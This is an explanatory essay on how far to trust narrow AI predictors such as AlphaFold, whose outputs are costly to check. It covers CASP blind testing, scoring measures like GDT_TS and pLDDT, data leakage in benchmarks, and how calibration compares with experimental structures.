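# Trust in narrow AI systems that beat experts but cannot be checked directly

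## What makes a prediction hard to check, and what would justify relying on it?

Narrow AI systems make one kind of prediction from one kind of input, such as the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence or the presence of a tumour from a breast X-ray. Some of them now outperform the specialists who do the same work. But the correct answer to any single question, called the ground truth, may take months, years or a great deal of money to obtain, and for most questions nobody will ever obtain it. Trusting such a system means acting on its output without waiting for that answer. Scientists, doctors and regulators defend this practice with evidence such as blind tests (on cases whose answers the predictors could not have seen), laboratory follow-up and clinical trials. Philosophers disagree over whether such evidence can make up for not understanding how a system works. General-purpose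 models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, do many kinds of task from written instructions, and by late 2026 they attempt some of the same predictions.

### A biologist with a predicted structure

Proteins carry out most of the tasks in living cells, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. Each protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues once they are in the chain, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. To find that shape by experiment, a biologist typically gets cells to make the protein in bulk, purifies it, crystallizes it, fires X-rays at the crystal and works out the positions of the atoms from the resulting pattern. Dustin Updike, a biologist at the MDI Biological Laboratory, recalls in *AlphaFold AI Program Reshapes Research* (Bever, 2026) that ten years ago a single structure took years and tens of thousands of dollars. AlphaFold, an AI system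 from Google DeepMind, can now predict a structure in five minutes.

Suppose a biologist has such a prediction for a protein nobody has crystallised. She could spend six months on the experiment, or she could plan her next two years around the predicted shape, for example by choosing to alter a residue because it seems to line a pocket where a drug might bind. If the shape is wrong, she may not find out until the end. Updike's laboratory takes a middle course. The team models a protein in AlphaFold, alters or tags it in living roundworms with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and watches how the animals respond. This tests an idea based on the predicted shape, which is cheaper than measuring the shape but less conclusive, because the idea could be right even if the shape is wrong.

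How accurate a predicted protein structure needs to be depends on its use. Paul Adams, a structural biologist quoted in the New Mexico Consortium's *Researchers Assess AlphaFold Model Accuracy*, considers AlphaFold's predictions very useful for broad comparisons of how proteins evolved. But he sees no substitute for experimental data when working out how a drug molecule docks, because the exact placement of side chains matters there.

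### What AlphaFold takes in and gives out

The user supplies a protein's sequence as a string of letters, one for each amino acid. The program searches sequence databases for related proteins, many from other species, and lines them up in a table called a multiple sequence alignment. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only if the other changes too, so two columns that vary together suggest two amino acids that lie close together. If experimenters have already solved the structure of a similar protein, the program can use it as a template.

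*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network that repeatedly updates two arrays, one for the aligned sequences and one with an entry for every pair of residues. The updates to the pair array work on triangles of residues, because the distances among any three points in space have to be consistent. A later stage treats each residue as a free-floating rigid piece, starts with all of them at the same point, and shifts and turns them into place. The network then runs again on its own output. The result is a set of coordinates for every atom heavier than hydrogen. A chain of 384 residues takes about a minute on a graphics processor, and one of 2,500 about two hours.

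DeepMind trained AlphaFold on the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of experimental structures. Jumper and colleagues say that it therefore produces the structure most likely to appear in a PDB entry. This is slightly different from predicting the shape a protein has in a cell, and the difference sometimes matters.

AlphaFold provides confidence scores with the coordinates to estimate how accurate its prediction is. The main score, pLDDT, runs from 0 to 100 for each residue and estimates how well the residue's distances to its neighbours would match those in an experimental structure. A small network inside AlphaFold learned to make this estimate during training, so pLDDT is also a prediction and can be wrong. According to *pLDDT*, a training page from the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), a value above 90 usually goes with an accurate backbone and accurate side chains,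 and a value above 70 with a correct backbone and some misplaced side chains. A value below 50 may mean that the region has no fixed shape in nature, or that it has one but AlphaFold lacks the information to find it.

All of that concerns local shape. Many proteins have several compact parts, called domains, and each domain can score well even when their predicted arrangement is unreliable. A separate score, the predicted aligned error (PAE), covers the arrangement. For each pair of residues, it gives the expected error in the position of one, in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), when the predicted and true structures are aligned on the other. EMBL-EBI's *PAE* illustrates the danger of ignoring this score with mediator of DNA damage checkpoint protein 1, whose two domains look adjacent in the predicted structure although the score shows that their relative position is essentially random.

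The 2021 system's accuracy drops substantially when the alignment holds fewer than about 30 related sequences, and it does much worse on proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with other, different proteins. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, predicts the positions of individual atoms and also handles DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules. According to EMBL-EBI's *How does AlphaFold 3 work?*, the newer system still relies heavily on related sequences for proteins and by default returns five candidate structures instead of one.

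### Ways the truth can be out of reach

Protein structure predictions are hard to check because experiments are expensive. *Impact*, an economic analysis from RCSB PDB, the American branch of the Protein Data Bank, assumes that regenerating one experimental structure costs $100,000 on average. In March 2026 RCSB PDB counted 250,441 entries, and scientists had deposited somewhat more than 20,000 in the preceding year. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* offered over 260 million predictions by September 2026. At those rates, testing every prediction by experiment would take about 13,000 years and cost $26 trillion. Even for human proteins, which get more attention than most, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) puts the share of residues with an experimental structure at 17%. Still, a laboratory can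 often check a single prediction if that prediction is important enough to it.

Spending more helps a screening programme much less. After a mammogram that looks clear, the programme has to wait to see whether it missed a tumour. Doctors call a missed cancer an interval cancer if it comes to light before the next screening round, or within two years after a woman's last scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) enrolled nearly 106,000 Swedish women from April 2021 to December 2022 and published the interval-cancer results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The software was several years old by the time a hospital could use those results to decide whether to rely on it.

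Weather forecasts, by contrast, can be checked within days and without extra work, so forecasters can test a model thousands of times. But they can't do this for the storms that matter most, because a storm stronger than any on record has no precedents to check against. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) recreated this situation by training the AI weather model FourCastNet on data from 1979 to 2015 with the strong tropical cyclones (Categories 3 to 5) removed. They then tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. On ordinary weather, the model did about as well as a version trained on all the data, so routine checks would not have revealed a problem. But it forecast Hurricane Lee, a Category 5 storm in 2023, as a moderate Category 3, and nothing in its output indicated the error.

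In materials science, the convenient way to check a prediction is with another calculation. A narrow system may propose thousands of new crystals, and researchers commonly test them by computing each one's energy with an approximate form of quantum mechanics and comparing it with the energies of competing compounds. Agreement with this proxy shows that the system reproduces the calculation, but chemists still have to find out whether the crystals can be made.

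Sometimes a prediction can be checked only against expert opinion. For example, the best available answer to whether a tissue sample shows early cancer may be the judgment of a few pathologists, who do not always agree. If a system became more accurate than the panel grading it, each case that the system got right and the panel got wrong would be recorded as the system's error.

In formal proof and chess, checking an answer takes far less work than finding it. A program can test every step of a formal proof against fixed rules, so a mathematician can accept a proof from a source she does not trust, provided that the formal statement means what she takes it to mean. Chess is nearly as easy to check, because every game ends in an undisputed result and a programmer can run thousands of games overnight. A grandmaster may not know why an engine plays a particular move but can still be sure that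 the engine wins. Checking an AlphaFold prediction, however, takes months, even though making the prediction takes only minutes.

### What it means to beat the experts

A hospital can check a junior radiologist's reading of a scan by asking a senior colleague to look again, because the senior colleague is right more often. Once a system outperforms the senior colleague too, her disagreement no longer settles which of them is right. If a system answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, an expert does so 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on 26 cases in 100, and the system will be right in 18 of those. A hospital that let the expert overrule the system would cut its accuracy from 90% to 80%.

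She remains useful, though. When the two agree, the system is right 97% of the time, and when they disagree, 69%. Disagreement is thus a poor reason to change the answer and a good reason to spend money on a biopsy. (The sums depend on the mistakes being unrelated. A system that learned from experts' labels may share the experts' blind spots, and then agreement is worth less.)

"Beats experts" can also mean different things. AlphaFold beats crystallographers on speed. Its large lead in accuracy in 2020 was over other prediction methods, at CASP, a recurring blind test that judges predictions against experimental results. In the Swedish trial, the claim concerns the share of cancers detected. Screening with AI support caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for the usual reading by two radiologists, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. On interval cancers, the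 trial's main outcome, Gommers and colleagues could conclude only that AI support was not worse by more than a preset margin. The software sorted the scans and assisted detection, but radiologists still read them, so the trial tested the combination. "Beats experts" can also mean being more accurate on average, but an average can hide a lot, as FourCastNet's storms show.

### Calibration, discrimination and two ways for a test to mislead

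Suppose a system attaches 90% confidence to each of 100 predictions, and experiments later show that 72 are right. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency, and this system is overconfident by 18 percentage points. For the biologist, growing a crystal to check the predicted structure takes six months, and she would lose two years by building on a wrong one, so the experiment saves time on average once the chance of error exceeds one in four. She should therefore grow the crystal, because the actual chance of error is 28%, although the stated 10% would have justified building on the prediction without it.

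Suppose the system also gives 60% confidence to another 100 predictions, of which 40 are right. It is overconfident again, but its scores are still informative because the predictions with the higher score are right more often. The ability of a score to rank correct predictions above incorrect ones is called discrimination. A common measure of it is how often a randomly drawn correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly drawn incorrect one, counting ties as half. Here that is 66%, compared with 50% for random scores. If the system had instead given 56% confidence to all 200 predictions, it would be perfectly calibrated, since 112 of the 200 are right, but the scores would not help in choosing which predictions to test.

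These definitions need a small adjustment for pLDDT because it estimates a degree of agreement with experiment, not a probability. If pLDDT is well calibrated, residues with a score of 90 average about 90 when their actual agreement is measured.

The example has so far assumed that the 72 verdicts are correct. In practice they come from a reference standard, the measurement or expert judgement used in place of the truth, and it may contain errors. If the questions have yes-or-no answers and the reference standard is wrong at random one time in ten, a system that scores 72 is really right about 77 or 78 times, and a flawless system would score only 90.

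The test cases also have to resemble the new case. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases developers trained or tested a system on and the cases people now use it on. If all 100 test proteins had hundreds of known relatives and the biologist's protein has twelve, she can learn little about it from the figure of 72%.

### Trusting the system and trusting one output

In the Biophysical Society's *What is the post AlphaFold era* (2026), a conference blogger describes some colleagues who distrust AlphaFold outright, others who worry about their jobs after it reproduced structures they had painstakingly solved, and others who use its predictions to plan experiments. Outright distrust and awe are both judgments about the whole system, but a biologist has to decide whether to rely on its prediction for one protein, and even a good system can give her a misleading answer.

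EMBL-EBI describes a case in which AlphaFold predicts a helical structure for the protein 4E-BP2 with a high confidence score (pLDDT). In nature, 4E-BP2 takes that shape only when bound to its partner and has no fixed structure on its own. AlphaFold's training data included the bound form. The prediction is fine when judged against the archive of known structures, but it would badly mislead anyone studying the unbound protein, despite AlphaFold's good record and the high score.

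Different grounds for trust bear on these two decisions. A confidence score concerns a single output, but it deserves weight only if somebody has compared many of the system's earlier scores with experimental results. A laboratory that tests a sample of 20 predictions out of 500 learns roughly how many of the rest are wrong, but not which ones. Knowing how the system works helps with both decisions. AlphaFold, for example, draws on related sequences, which is a reason to expect good results in well-studied protein families and to be wary when a protein has few relatives, even though nobody can follow the calculation closely enough to confirm a particular helix.

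Institutions support trust in the system. Test organisers keep the answers secret, regulators can withdraw a product, and archives keep predictions open to inspection. These arrangements can change. Randolph's *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* reported in August 2026 that the company had dissolved the group, although the public database and prediction server remain available.

People most often cite a system's track record as the reason to rely on it, but how far that record justifies relying on it depends on what was tested. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, said in 2020 that AlphaFold had "largely solved" structure prediction. Randolph points out that the phrase applies to a specific benchmark. Many proteins switch among several shapes as they work, and researchers still struggle to predict those shapes.

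## How do blind tests show that a system is accurate?

The benchmark behind Moult's remark is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which has taken place every two years since 1994. Its entrants cannot look up the answers, so a high score is strong evidence that a system can predict the structures in the test. A biologist who works on a protein outside the test also needs to know how closely it resembles the ones in CASP.

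### How a round of CASP works

CASP starts each round by asking laboratories for structures they are about to solve. It accepted proposals for these test cases, or targets, for its seventeenth round, CASP17, until 10 July 2026 (CASP, 2026). To keep the test blind, laboratories must keep their data out of papers, preprints, conference material and the Protein Data Bank until the predictions are in. In return, CASP offers them co-authorship of a journal article. Laboratories can also deposit a structure in the archive with an eight-week hold on its release, according to *Call for Targets* from PDBj, the archive's Japanese branch.

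The organisers then publish the target's sequence and hold back its structure. Many targets are complexes of several chains. For these, the organisers also withhold the number of copies of each chain until a second stage, because a biologist may not know it either. An automated server has about three days to respond and a human team about two weeks. During the 2026 season, CASP (2026) listed 269 registered groups, 74 of them servers.

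Once the laboratories submit their coordinates, a separate team of assessors judges each category. Assessors may not compete in the category they judge, and entrants may not contact them directly. Where possible, the assessors reuse measures from earlier rounds so that results stay comparable. CAPRI, a sister experiment with its own evaluators, also assesses many of the complexes. CAPRI's *Round 65* covered 54 targets from the 2026 season. The organisers put all the predictions and scores online, and a sceptic can recompute the scores once the experimental structures are public.

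The secrecy depends on the laboratories, since the people who solve a structure could share it with a friend. But leaking one or two targets would do little to improve a group's ranking across several dozen targets.

### GDT_TS, the main measure of accuracy

For single proteins the usual measure is GDT_TS, short for "global distance test, total score". Assessors lay the predicted chain over the experimental one and look at the alpha carbons, one central atom in each residue. They work out what percentage of these atoms lie within 1 ångström of their experimental positions, then within 2, 4 and 8 ångströms, and take the average:

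GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

Suppose a protein has ten residues whose alpha carbons, after the overlay, are off by 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.3, 1.8, 2.5, 3.6, 6 and 11 ångströms. For scale, neighbouring alpha carbons in a chain are about 3.8 ångströms apart. Four of the ten are within 1 ångström, six within 2, eight within 4 and nine within 8, so the score is (40 + 60 + 80 + 90) / 4, or 67.5 out of 100. This example uses one overlay for all four cutoffs, but the real program looks for the best overlay at each cutoff separately.

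If the last residue were off by 30 ångströms instead of 11, the score would still be 67.5. An older measure, the root-mean-square deviation, would more than double, from 4.3 to 9.8 ångströms, because it squares each error before averaging. One floppy tail therefore can't ruin a good model's GDT_TS score, but a high score can also hide a serious mistake. A model of a 300-residue protein with 270 residues in exactly the right place and 30 far away scores 90, even if those 30 form the pocket that the biologist cares about. GDT_TS also leaves out side chains, which Adams considers essential for working out how a drug docks.

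### The record up to CASP16

In 2018, predictors got the overall fold of most targets right for the first time. DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 two years later, at CASP14. Moult told Fortune (2020) that across more than 100 proteins it was accurate to about the width of an atom in two-thirds of cases, and highly accurate in most of the others. Jumper and colleagues give its median backbone error as 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next best method. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026) tracked the best model submitted by any group for each target. The median GDT_TS of these models passed 90 in 2020, which they credit to AlphaFold 2. Models of complexes also improved greatly in 2022, once groups had adapted the same technology to predict them.

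At CASP16 in 2024, the best scores for single proteins were almost the same as in 2022, although AlphaFold 3 had come out in between. Kryshtafovych and colleagues attribute this to errors in the experimental structures used as the reference. For most proteins, the predictions now seem to agree with those structures about as well as the errors allow. In three cases, the comparison led an assessor to suggest improvements to the experimental structure. This explanation does not cover every target, because large proteins are still hard to predict accurately. Of the 54 proteins or parts of proteins in this category, 21 had a best score below 90, and 18 of those came from targets of 500 residues or more.

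Elsewhere the results were much more mixed.

| Category in CASP16 | Test cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single proteins | 54 | Mostly near the experimental limit, worse for large proteins |
| Protein complexes | 40 | Median contact score about 0.8 out of 1 |
| Antibodies and nanobodies bound to their targets | 8 | Poor scores for three |
| RNA | 42 | Almost all poor without a related known structure |
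| Proteins with small molecules | 228 | About half of AlphaFold 3's placements good enough for a chemist |
| Molecules with several distinct shapes | 10 | Accurate structures of previously unknown shapes for one |

The contact score for complexes combines the share of predicted contacts between chains that are real with the share of real contacts that the predicted structure includes. Antibody complexes are hard to predict, probably because an antibody and its target have not evolved together, so AlphaFold lacks the paired mutations it relies on. For RNA, deep learning did no better than older methods. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is a shortage of training data, since the PDB holds far fewer RNA structures than protein structures.

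The success rate for small molecules depends heavily on how much error is allowed. Computational chemists usually accept 2.5 ångströms. Kryshtafovych and colleagues doubt that this is accurate enough for a chemist deciding which compound to make next, and suggest 1 ångström, which AlphaFold 3 meets about half the time. Predictions of how tightly the molecules bind were worse. Their rank correlation with experiment (Kendall's tau) was 0.42, which means that about 71% of pairs of molecules were in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The results did not improve when the organisers gave entrants the experimental structures and let them try again, so a correct structure was evidently not enough to predict binding accurately.

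### CASP17

The assessors' results for CASP17 were due online the day before the conference opened in Rome on 30 November 2026. That day the Chinese news agency Xinhua published *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), a story about the winners. It reported that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin had come first in several rankings, including those for single proteins, complexes, and immune complexes such as antibodies bound to their targets. The team's system runs several prediction engines side by side and chooses from the structures they produce.

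Mao and Yang got their information from the supercomputing centre, which is half of the winning team, and they report rankings without accuracy scores. A ranking is weak grounds for trust, because the best of a hundred groups at predicting immune complexes could still get most of them wrong. We therefore can't tell from their story whether anyone has overcome the failures of 2024. The assessors' scores for each category would settle the question.

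### Why the answers have to be hidden

A developer who doesn't want to wait two years for the next round can train the system on some known structures and test it on the rest. But the test answers, or something close to them, can get into the training data, a problem called data leakage. The system can then score well through memorization. How much leaks depends on how the developer splits the data.

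The simplest method is to split the data at random, but the test data may then be too similar to the training data. *Protein B-factor modeling with local magnitude* (2026) describes a model that predicts B-factors, which reflect how much each atom's position in a crystal is blurred. Its predictions correlated better with experiment when the researchers set aside random residues than when they set aside whole proteins. But in the first case the model had trained on other residues of the same proteins, so the higher correlation is no guide to its performance on a new protein. Setting aside whole proteins at random fixes this, but near-duplicates can still end up in both the training and test sets. The PDB contains many of them, such as one protein solved many times with different drugs attached, or the mouse and human versions of the same protein.

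Many developers instead split the data by date, training on everything released before a certain day and testing on what came later. This is close to how people will use the system, but laboratories keep studying the same protein families, so new structures often resemble ones in the training data. *Calpha* (2026), which presents a language model that predicts structures, includes a check on 200 structures released in the first seven weeks of 2025. Copying the nearest structure in the training data scored 0.844 on this set, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and anything above 0.5 usually means the right overall fold. A system that scored 0.85 there might have learned little more than how to find a related protein.

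The strictest option is to split by similarity, removing test cases that resemble anything in the training data. *HyInv Technical Report* (2026), on a protein-design system, combines this with a date cutoff. The system's developers took 121 chains from recent PDB entries, screened them for relatedness to entries from before 2025, and fixed the list before running the evaluation. Some related proteins can still remain in the test set, because two proteins may keep the same shape after their sequences have become too different for a search to match them.

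Strict filtering can also remove most of the test set. *Rethinking Benchmarks and Models for Enzyme Specificity Prediction* (2026) describes a test set of 45 reactions for EnzymeCAGE, a system that predicts which enzymes act on which molecules. Six reactions were left after the researchers removed every enzyme and every starting molecule that appeared in EnzymeCAGE's training data.

However developers split their data, they still have the answers, so they can pick the version that scores best on the test. Suppose a team builds 20 versions of a system, each right 70% of the time, tries them all on the same 50 cases and publishes the best result. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the best score will be about 82% through luck alone. To prevent this, the *Calpha* team made all its development choices on a separate set of 334 chains, and the *HyInv* team ran each test panel once for the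 final comparison. Readers have to trust that the teams did so, which they don't need to do at CASP because entrants there don't have the answers and can't use them to choose a version.

Blind testing stops entrants from looking up the answer or reporting only the best of many attempts. But CASP lets them use related structures that are already public, as any biologist would, so a blind target can still be easy. In 2024, this made predictions for molecules with several shapes harder to judge, because the archive held similar shapes and it was difficult to tell whether the best models had drawn on them.

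### From the test proteins to the biologist's protein

CASP's targets are molecules that a laboratory chose to study and managed to solve. In CASP16, 56 laboratories supplied 101 of them, nearly all solved by X-ray crystallography or cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen molecules. Both methods work best on molecules that hold still. CASP therefore has few targets that are hard to solve by either method, and it can miss a system's poor performance on such proteins. A protein like 4E-BP2 on its own has no fixed shape, so there is no single structure to compare a prediction with.

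A hundred targets also include only a few proteins of some kinds. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found predictions for membrane proteins as accurate as those for soluble ones, but they had only 15 cases from three rounds. If a method failed badly on one membrane protein in ten, a sample of 15 would contain no failures about a fifth of the time. They also found that the number of related sequences made little difference to accuracy, whereas Jumper and colleagues had reported that accuracy fell substantially below about 30 sequences. The two findings are compatible, because CASP16 had very few targets with so few related sequences. The 228 complexes with small molecules were also less varied than their number suggests, because 189 involved a single protein, autotaxin.

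Comparing medians can miss rare bad failures. On the single proteins of CASP16, a public server running AlphaFold 2 had the same median GDT_TS as the AlphaFold 3 server, but on seven targets, about one in eight, AlphaFold 2 scored more than 10 points lower. Three of those seven were viral proteins.

The headline scores also make the field look more accurate than it is, because they use the best model from any group, picked after the answer was known. With small molecules, nearly every target had an accurate model from at least one group, but most individual methods had a substantial number of poor results. A biologist would need a reliable confidence score to tell the good model from the bad ones. Leading groups may also generate thousands of candidates for one target, while she may run a public server once. The public servers' scores are therefore the ones that apply to her, and for single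 proteins they were only slightly below the best group's.

The organisers have responded to the shortage of hard cases by looking for them. The categories for CASP17 were immune complexes, small molecules, RNA and DNA, molecules with several shapes, confidence scores, and "difficult" proteins, meaning those in membranes, those with few known relatives and those with more than 1,000 residues. As a rule of thumb, CASP asked laboratories for structures that AlphaFold 3 models poorly, and said that those it can already model well are probably not worth submitting.

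Picking targets for their difficulty helps CASP find weaknesses but makes it a worse measure of everyday accuracy. A low average on such targets would understate how well a system does on ordinary proteins, and would not mean that predictions had become worse. The rule of thumb could also bias the comparison between systems. If laboratories do select targets on which AlphaFold 3 fails, a rival that is no better overall but fails on different proteins will appear to beat it. The organisers acknowledge that hard targets are also harder to find.

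The evidence from CASP is most useful to the biologist if her protein is moderate in size, holds a stable shape and has many known relatives. She can then expect a good public server to predict its backbone close to what an experiment would show. If she is studying an antibody bound to its target or an RNA molecule unlike any known one, the CASP results are a reason to do the experiment.

### Who pays for the test

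The experimental structures used to check predictions would be the most expensive part of CASP, but the organisers get them for free because laboratories are already solving them. At RCSB PDB's estimate of $100,000 a structure, the 101 targets of CASP16 would have cost about $10 million to produce. By comparison, the US National Institutes of Health grant record *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)* (2023) shows $638,990 for that year to the University of California, Davis, which hosts the project. The arrangement saves a lot of money, but it leaves CASP dependent on whatever structures laboratories happen to be working on.

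In 2025 even the small part of the bill nearly went unpaid. According to a *Science* report that boboviz (2025) reposted on a message board, in *CASP17?*, the NIH money had run out while a request to renew an $800,000 grant went unanswered. Emergency support from the university was due to end on 8 August, along with the jobs of the two researchers who ran the programme. In late July the news site STAT reported that Google DeepMind would make a one-time gift of undisclosed size to keep CASP going for about 12 months. CASP17 went ahead the following spring.

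Google DeepMind, which developed AlphaFold, helped to fund CASP after the test had established AlphaFold's reputation. Most entrants now use some version of AlphaFold in their own systems. John Jumper of Google DeepMind, first author of the 2021 AlphaFold paper, sits on CASP's seven-member scientific advisory board, as does David Baker of the University of Washington, whose laboratory develops competing methods.

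It would be hard for a sponsor to bias CASP's scores, because outside laboratories supply the targets and hold the answers, assessors from universities and research institutes do the judging, and anyone can check the predictions. A more realistic worry is that a sponsor could influence what CASP tests, since it would benefit from categories in which its own system does well. The choice for CASP17, however, was to move towards areas where AlphaFold does badly. CASP is still vulnerable because a single funder, public or private, can end it by not renewing support. In July 2025 Moult was looking for money from foundations and other countries, which would make CASP less dependent on any one funder.

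## Do the system's own confidence scores match experimental error?

CASP measures a system's accuracy across a hundred or so targets, but a biologist with one protein has to judge its predicted structure by the scores AlphaFold attaches to it. These scores match experimental results fairly well when used for what they estimate, which for pLDDT is local shape. They are a poorer guide to how far an atom lies from its true position, and they can be badly wrong as estimates of the probability that two proteins fit together as predicted.

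### How AlphaFold learns to estimate its own error

During training, AlphaFold predicts the structures of proteins that already have experimental structures in the PDB, so the training program can measure each error immediately. The small network that produces pLDDT takes the main network's final internal values for a residue and predicts the residue's score on the local distance difference test (lDDT). Jumper and colleagues divided the range of possible scores into bins, and the small network gives each bin a probability. The training program adjusts the network to make the correct bin more probable. pLDDT is the average score across the bins, weighted by these probabilities.

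The test compares distances, and *AlphaFold model quality self‐assessment improvement via deep graph learning* sets out the steps. For one residue, the program finds every other alpha carbon within 15 ångströms in the experimental structure. It compares each of those distances with the same distance in the prediction and works out what share of them agree to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. The result is the average of the four shares:

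lDDT = (F0.5 + F1 + F2 + F4) / 4

Suppose a residue has five neighbours in range, and the predicted distances to them are off by 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 1.5 and 3 ångströms. Two of the five errors are below 0.5 ångströms, three are below 1, four are below 2 and all five are below 4, so the residue scores the average of 40, 60, 80 and 100, which is 70.

Unlike GDT_TS, this calculation does not lay one structure over the other. *lDDT* (2013), which set out the test, points out that measures based on such an overlay depend heavily on how a protein's domains have moved. CASP had the same problem when it asked entrants to predict each atom's error in ångströms, because that error changes with the overlay and with how assessors divide the target (Fadini, Studer and Read, *Model Quality Assessment for CASP16*, 2025). From 2022 it used pLDDT instead.

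A network that learned to grade itself on its training proteins might be too generous with new ones. Jumper and colleagues checked this on 10,795 chains that the PDB released after their training data ended. The line that best fitted the results was

actual lDDT = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17

A chain with a pLDDT of 90 therefore scored about 88.6 on average, which is very good calibration. The correlation was 0.76, so pLDDT accounted for about 58% of the variation in scores among chains, and a particular chain's score could still be far from the average for its pLDDT.

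### What pLDDT, PAE and ipTM each cover

AlphaFold 2's pLDDT scores only alpha carbons, so it is only indirect evidence about side chains. *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution* notes that AlphaFold 3's version covers all atoms. Users also have more reason to check the score with AlphaFold 3. AlphaFold 2 tends to draw a region with no fixed shape as a loose ribbon, which is easy to recognize. According to EMBL-EBI's *What AlphaFold 3 struggles with*, AlphaFold 3 occasionally draws a convincing helix there instead, and a low pLDDT, usually well below 50, is then the main sign that the helix is spurious.

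The 15-ångström limit matters more, because it means two domains can both have a high pLDDT even when their arrangement is wrong. AlphaFold estimates error in the arrangement with the predicted aligned error (PAE), which it computes from its array of residue pairs.

A protein of 300 residues has 90,000 PAE values, so AlphaFold condenses them into single numbers. Its pTM is an estimate for the whole structure, and its ipTM is an estimate for how separate chains fit together. Both imitate an older measure of accuracy, the TM-score, for which *Controlling Repetition in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives the formula:

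TM = (1/L) × Σ 1 / (1 + (dᵢ/d₀)²), where d₀ = 1.24 × ∛(L − 15) − 1.8

Here L is the number of residues and dᵢ is the distance between the predicted and true positions of residue i. The scale d₀ grows with the protein's length, so that long and short proteins get comparable scores. AlphaFold can't calculate dᵢ without the true structure, so it uses the PAE instead. For ipTM, it aligns on one residue and averages over the residues in the other chains. It repeats this for every residue and takes the highest average.

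If the other chain has 140 residues, d₀ is 4.4 ångströms. A residue with an expected error of 2.2 ångströms then contributes 0.8 to the average, and one with an expected error of 13.2 contributes 0.1. If half of the chain has each expected error, ipTM is 0.45, which is an average score and not a 45% probability. That could happen when the part that binds is well placed and the rest is a loose tail. But ipTM would also be 0.45 if every residue had an expected error of about 4.9 ångströms, which would be much worse for anyone interested in the binding site.

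Combining the scores into one can hide a bad overall arrangement. *CONFIDE* (2025) describes a ranking score from Boltz-1, a system similar to AlphaFold 3, that gives pLDDT a weight of 0.8 and pTM a weight of 0.2. A structure with excellent local shape (pLDDT 0.9) but a doubtful overall arrangement (pTM 0.3) still gets 0.78.

### Comparing predictions with X-ray maps

To measure the errors in ångströms, researchers need a reference standard. The obvious one is the structure in the PDB, but that structure is partly an interpretation. X-ray data give a three-dimensional map of electron density, and a crystallographer builds the atoms into it, using judgement where the map is blurred. After 2020, CASP's organisers suggested that some of AlphaFold's apparent errors might be errors in the deposited structures.

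*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) tested this against experimental maps. The researchers took structures that laboratories had deposited between December 2021 and May 2022, recomputed the maps from the raw X-ray data without using the deposited structures, and kept the 102 cases with the best maps. Turning X-ray data into a map requires a provisional model. The team used AlphaFold's predictions for this, so any bias left in the maps should favour AlphaFold.

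The deposited structures fitted the maps much better than the predictions did, with an average correlation of 0.86 against 0.56. Individual predictions varied widely. One had a correlation of 0.72 and a typical backbone error of 0.5 ångströms, while another had a correlation of 0.44 and a typical error of 2.1 ångströms, and was wrong in a stretch with pLDDT above 90.

This comparison slightly disadvantages AlphaFold, because crystallographers fitted each deposited structure to data from that particular crystal. Proteins also flex, and neighbouring molecules in a crystal distort them. The team therefore collected 926 pairs of PDB structures in which the same protein had crystallized in two different packings, and measured how much the two structures in each pair differed. The table gives the distance between matching alpha carbons when the whole chains are overlaid.

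| Comparison | Median difference (Å) | Share over 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction with pLDDT above 90 | 0.6 | 10% |
| Prediction with pLDDT from 80 to 90 | 1.1 | 22% |
| Prediction with pLDDT from 70 to 80 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Prediction with pLDDT below 70 | 3.5 | 77% |
| Same protein in two crystals | 0.3 | 5% |

The error rises steadily as pLDDT falls, so the score is informative. But even in the top band, the median error is twice the difference between two crystal structures of the same protein. This is compatible with CASP's finding that the best predictions of single proteins are now about as good as the experimental structures allow, because GDT_TS gives the same full score to any error below 1 ångström, whether it is 0.3 or 0.6.

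Suppose the biologist's protein has 300 residues, of which 200 have a pLDDT above 90, 60 are between 80 and 90, and 40 are between 70 and 80. The number she should expect to be off by more than 2 ångströms is

200 × 0.10 + 60 × 0.22 + 40 × 0.33 = 20 + 13.2 + 13.2 ≈ 46

Twenty of those 46 are in the highest-confidence band because it contains most of the protein. If she ignored everything below 90, she would have fewer errors but would not know where they were.

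The median doesn't reflect errors of this kind, and an average would be no better. A few atoms are so far out of place that the errors don't follow the bell curve typical of ordinary measurement noise. Terwilliger and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the median together with the share of very large errors.

To test side chains, they moved each predicted one onto the deposited backbone, so that a misplaced backbone would not count against it. They included only residues with a pLDDT of at least 70 that did not touch a neighbouring molecule in the crystal. Of these side chains, 20% differed from the deposited ones by 1.5 ångströms or more, and 7% were clearly incompatible with the X-ray data. The figures for pairs of crystals were 6% and 2%. Because the comparison with the X-ray data catches only clear cases, the team puts the true rate of disagreement between 7% and 20%.

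AlphaFold's side chains were incompatible with the data for 53 of the 733 residues that the papers describing these structures mention by name. That is again 7%, although predictions might be expected to be better for the residues biologists care about, since evolution constrains them more tightly.

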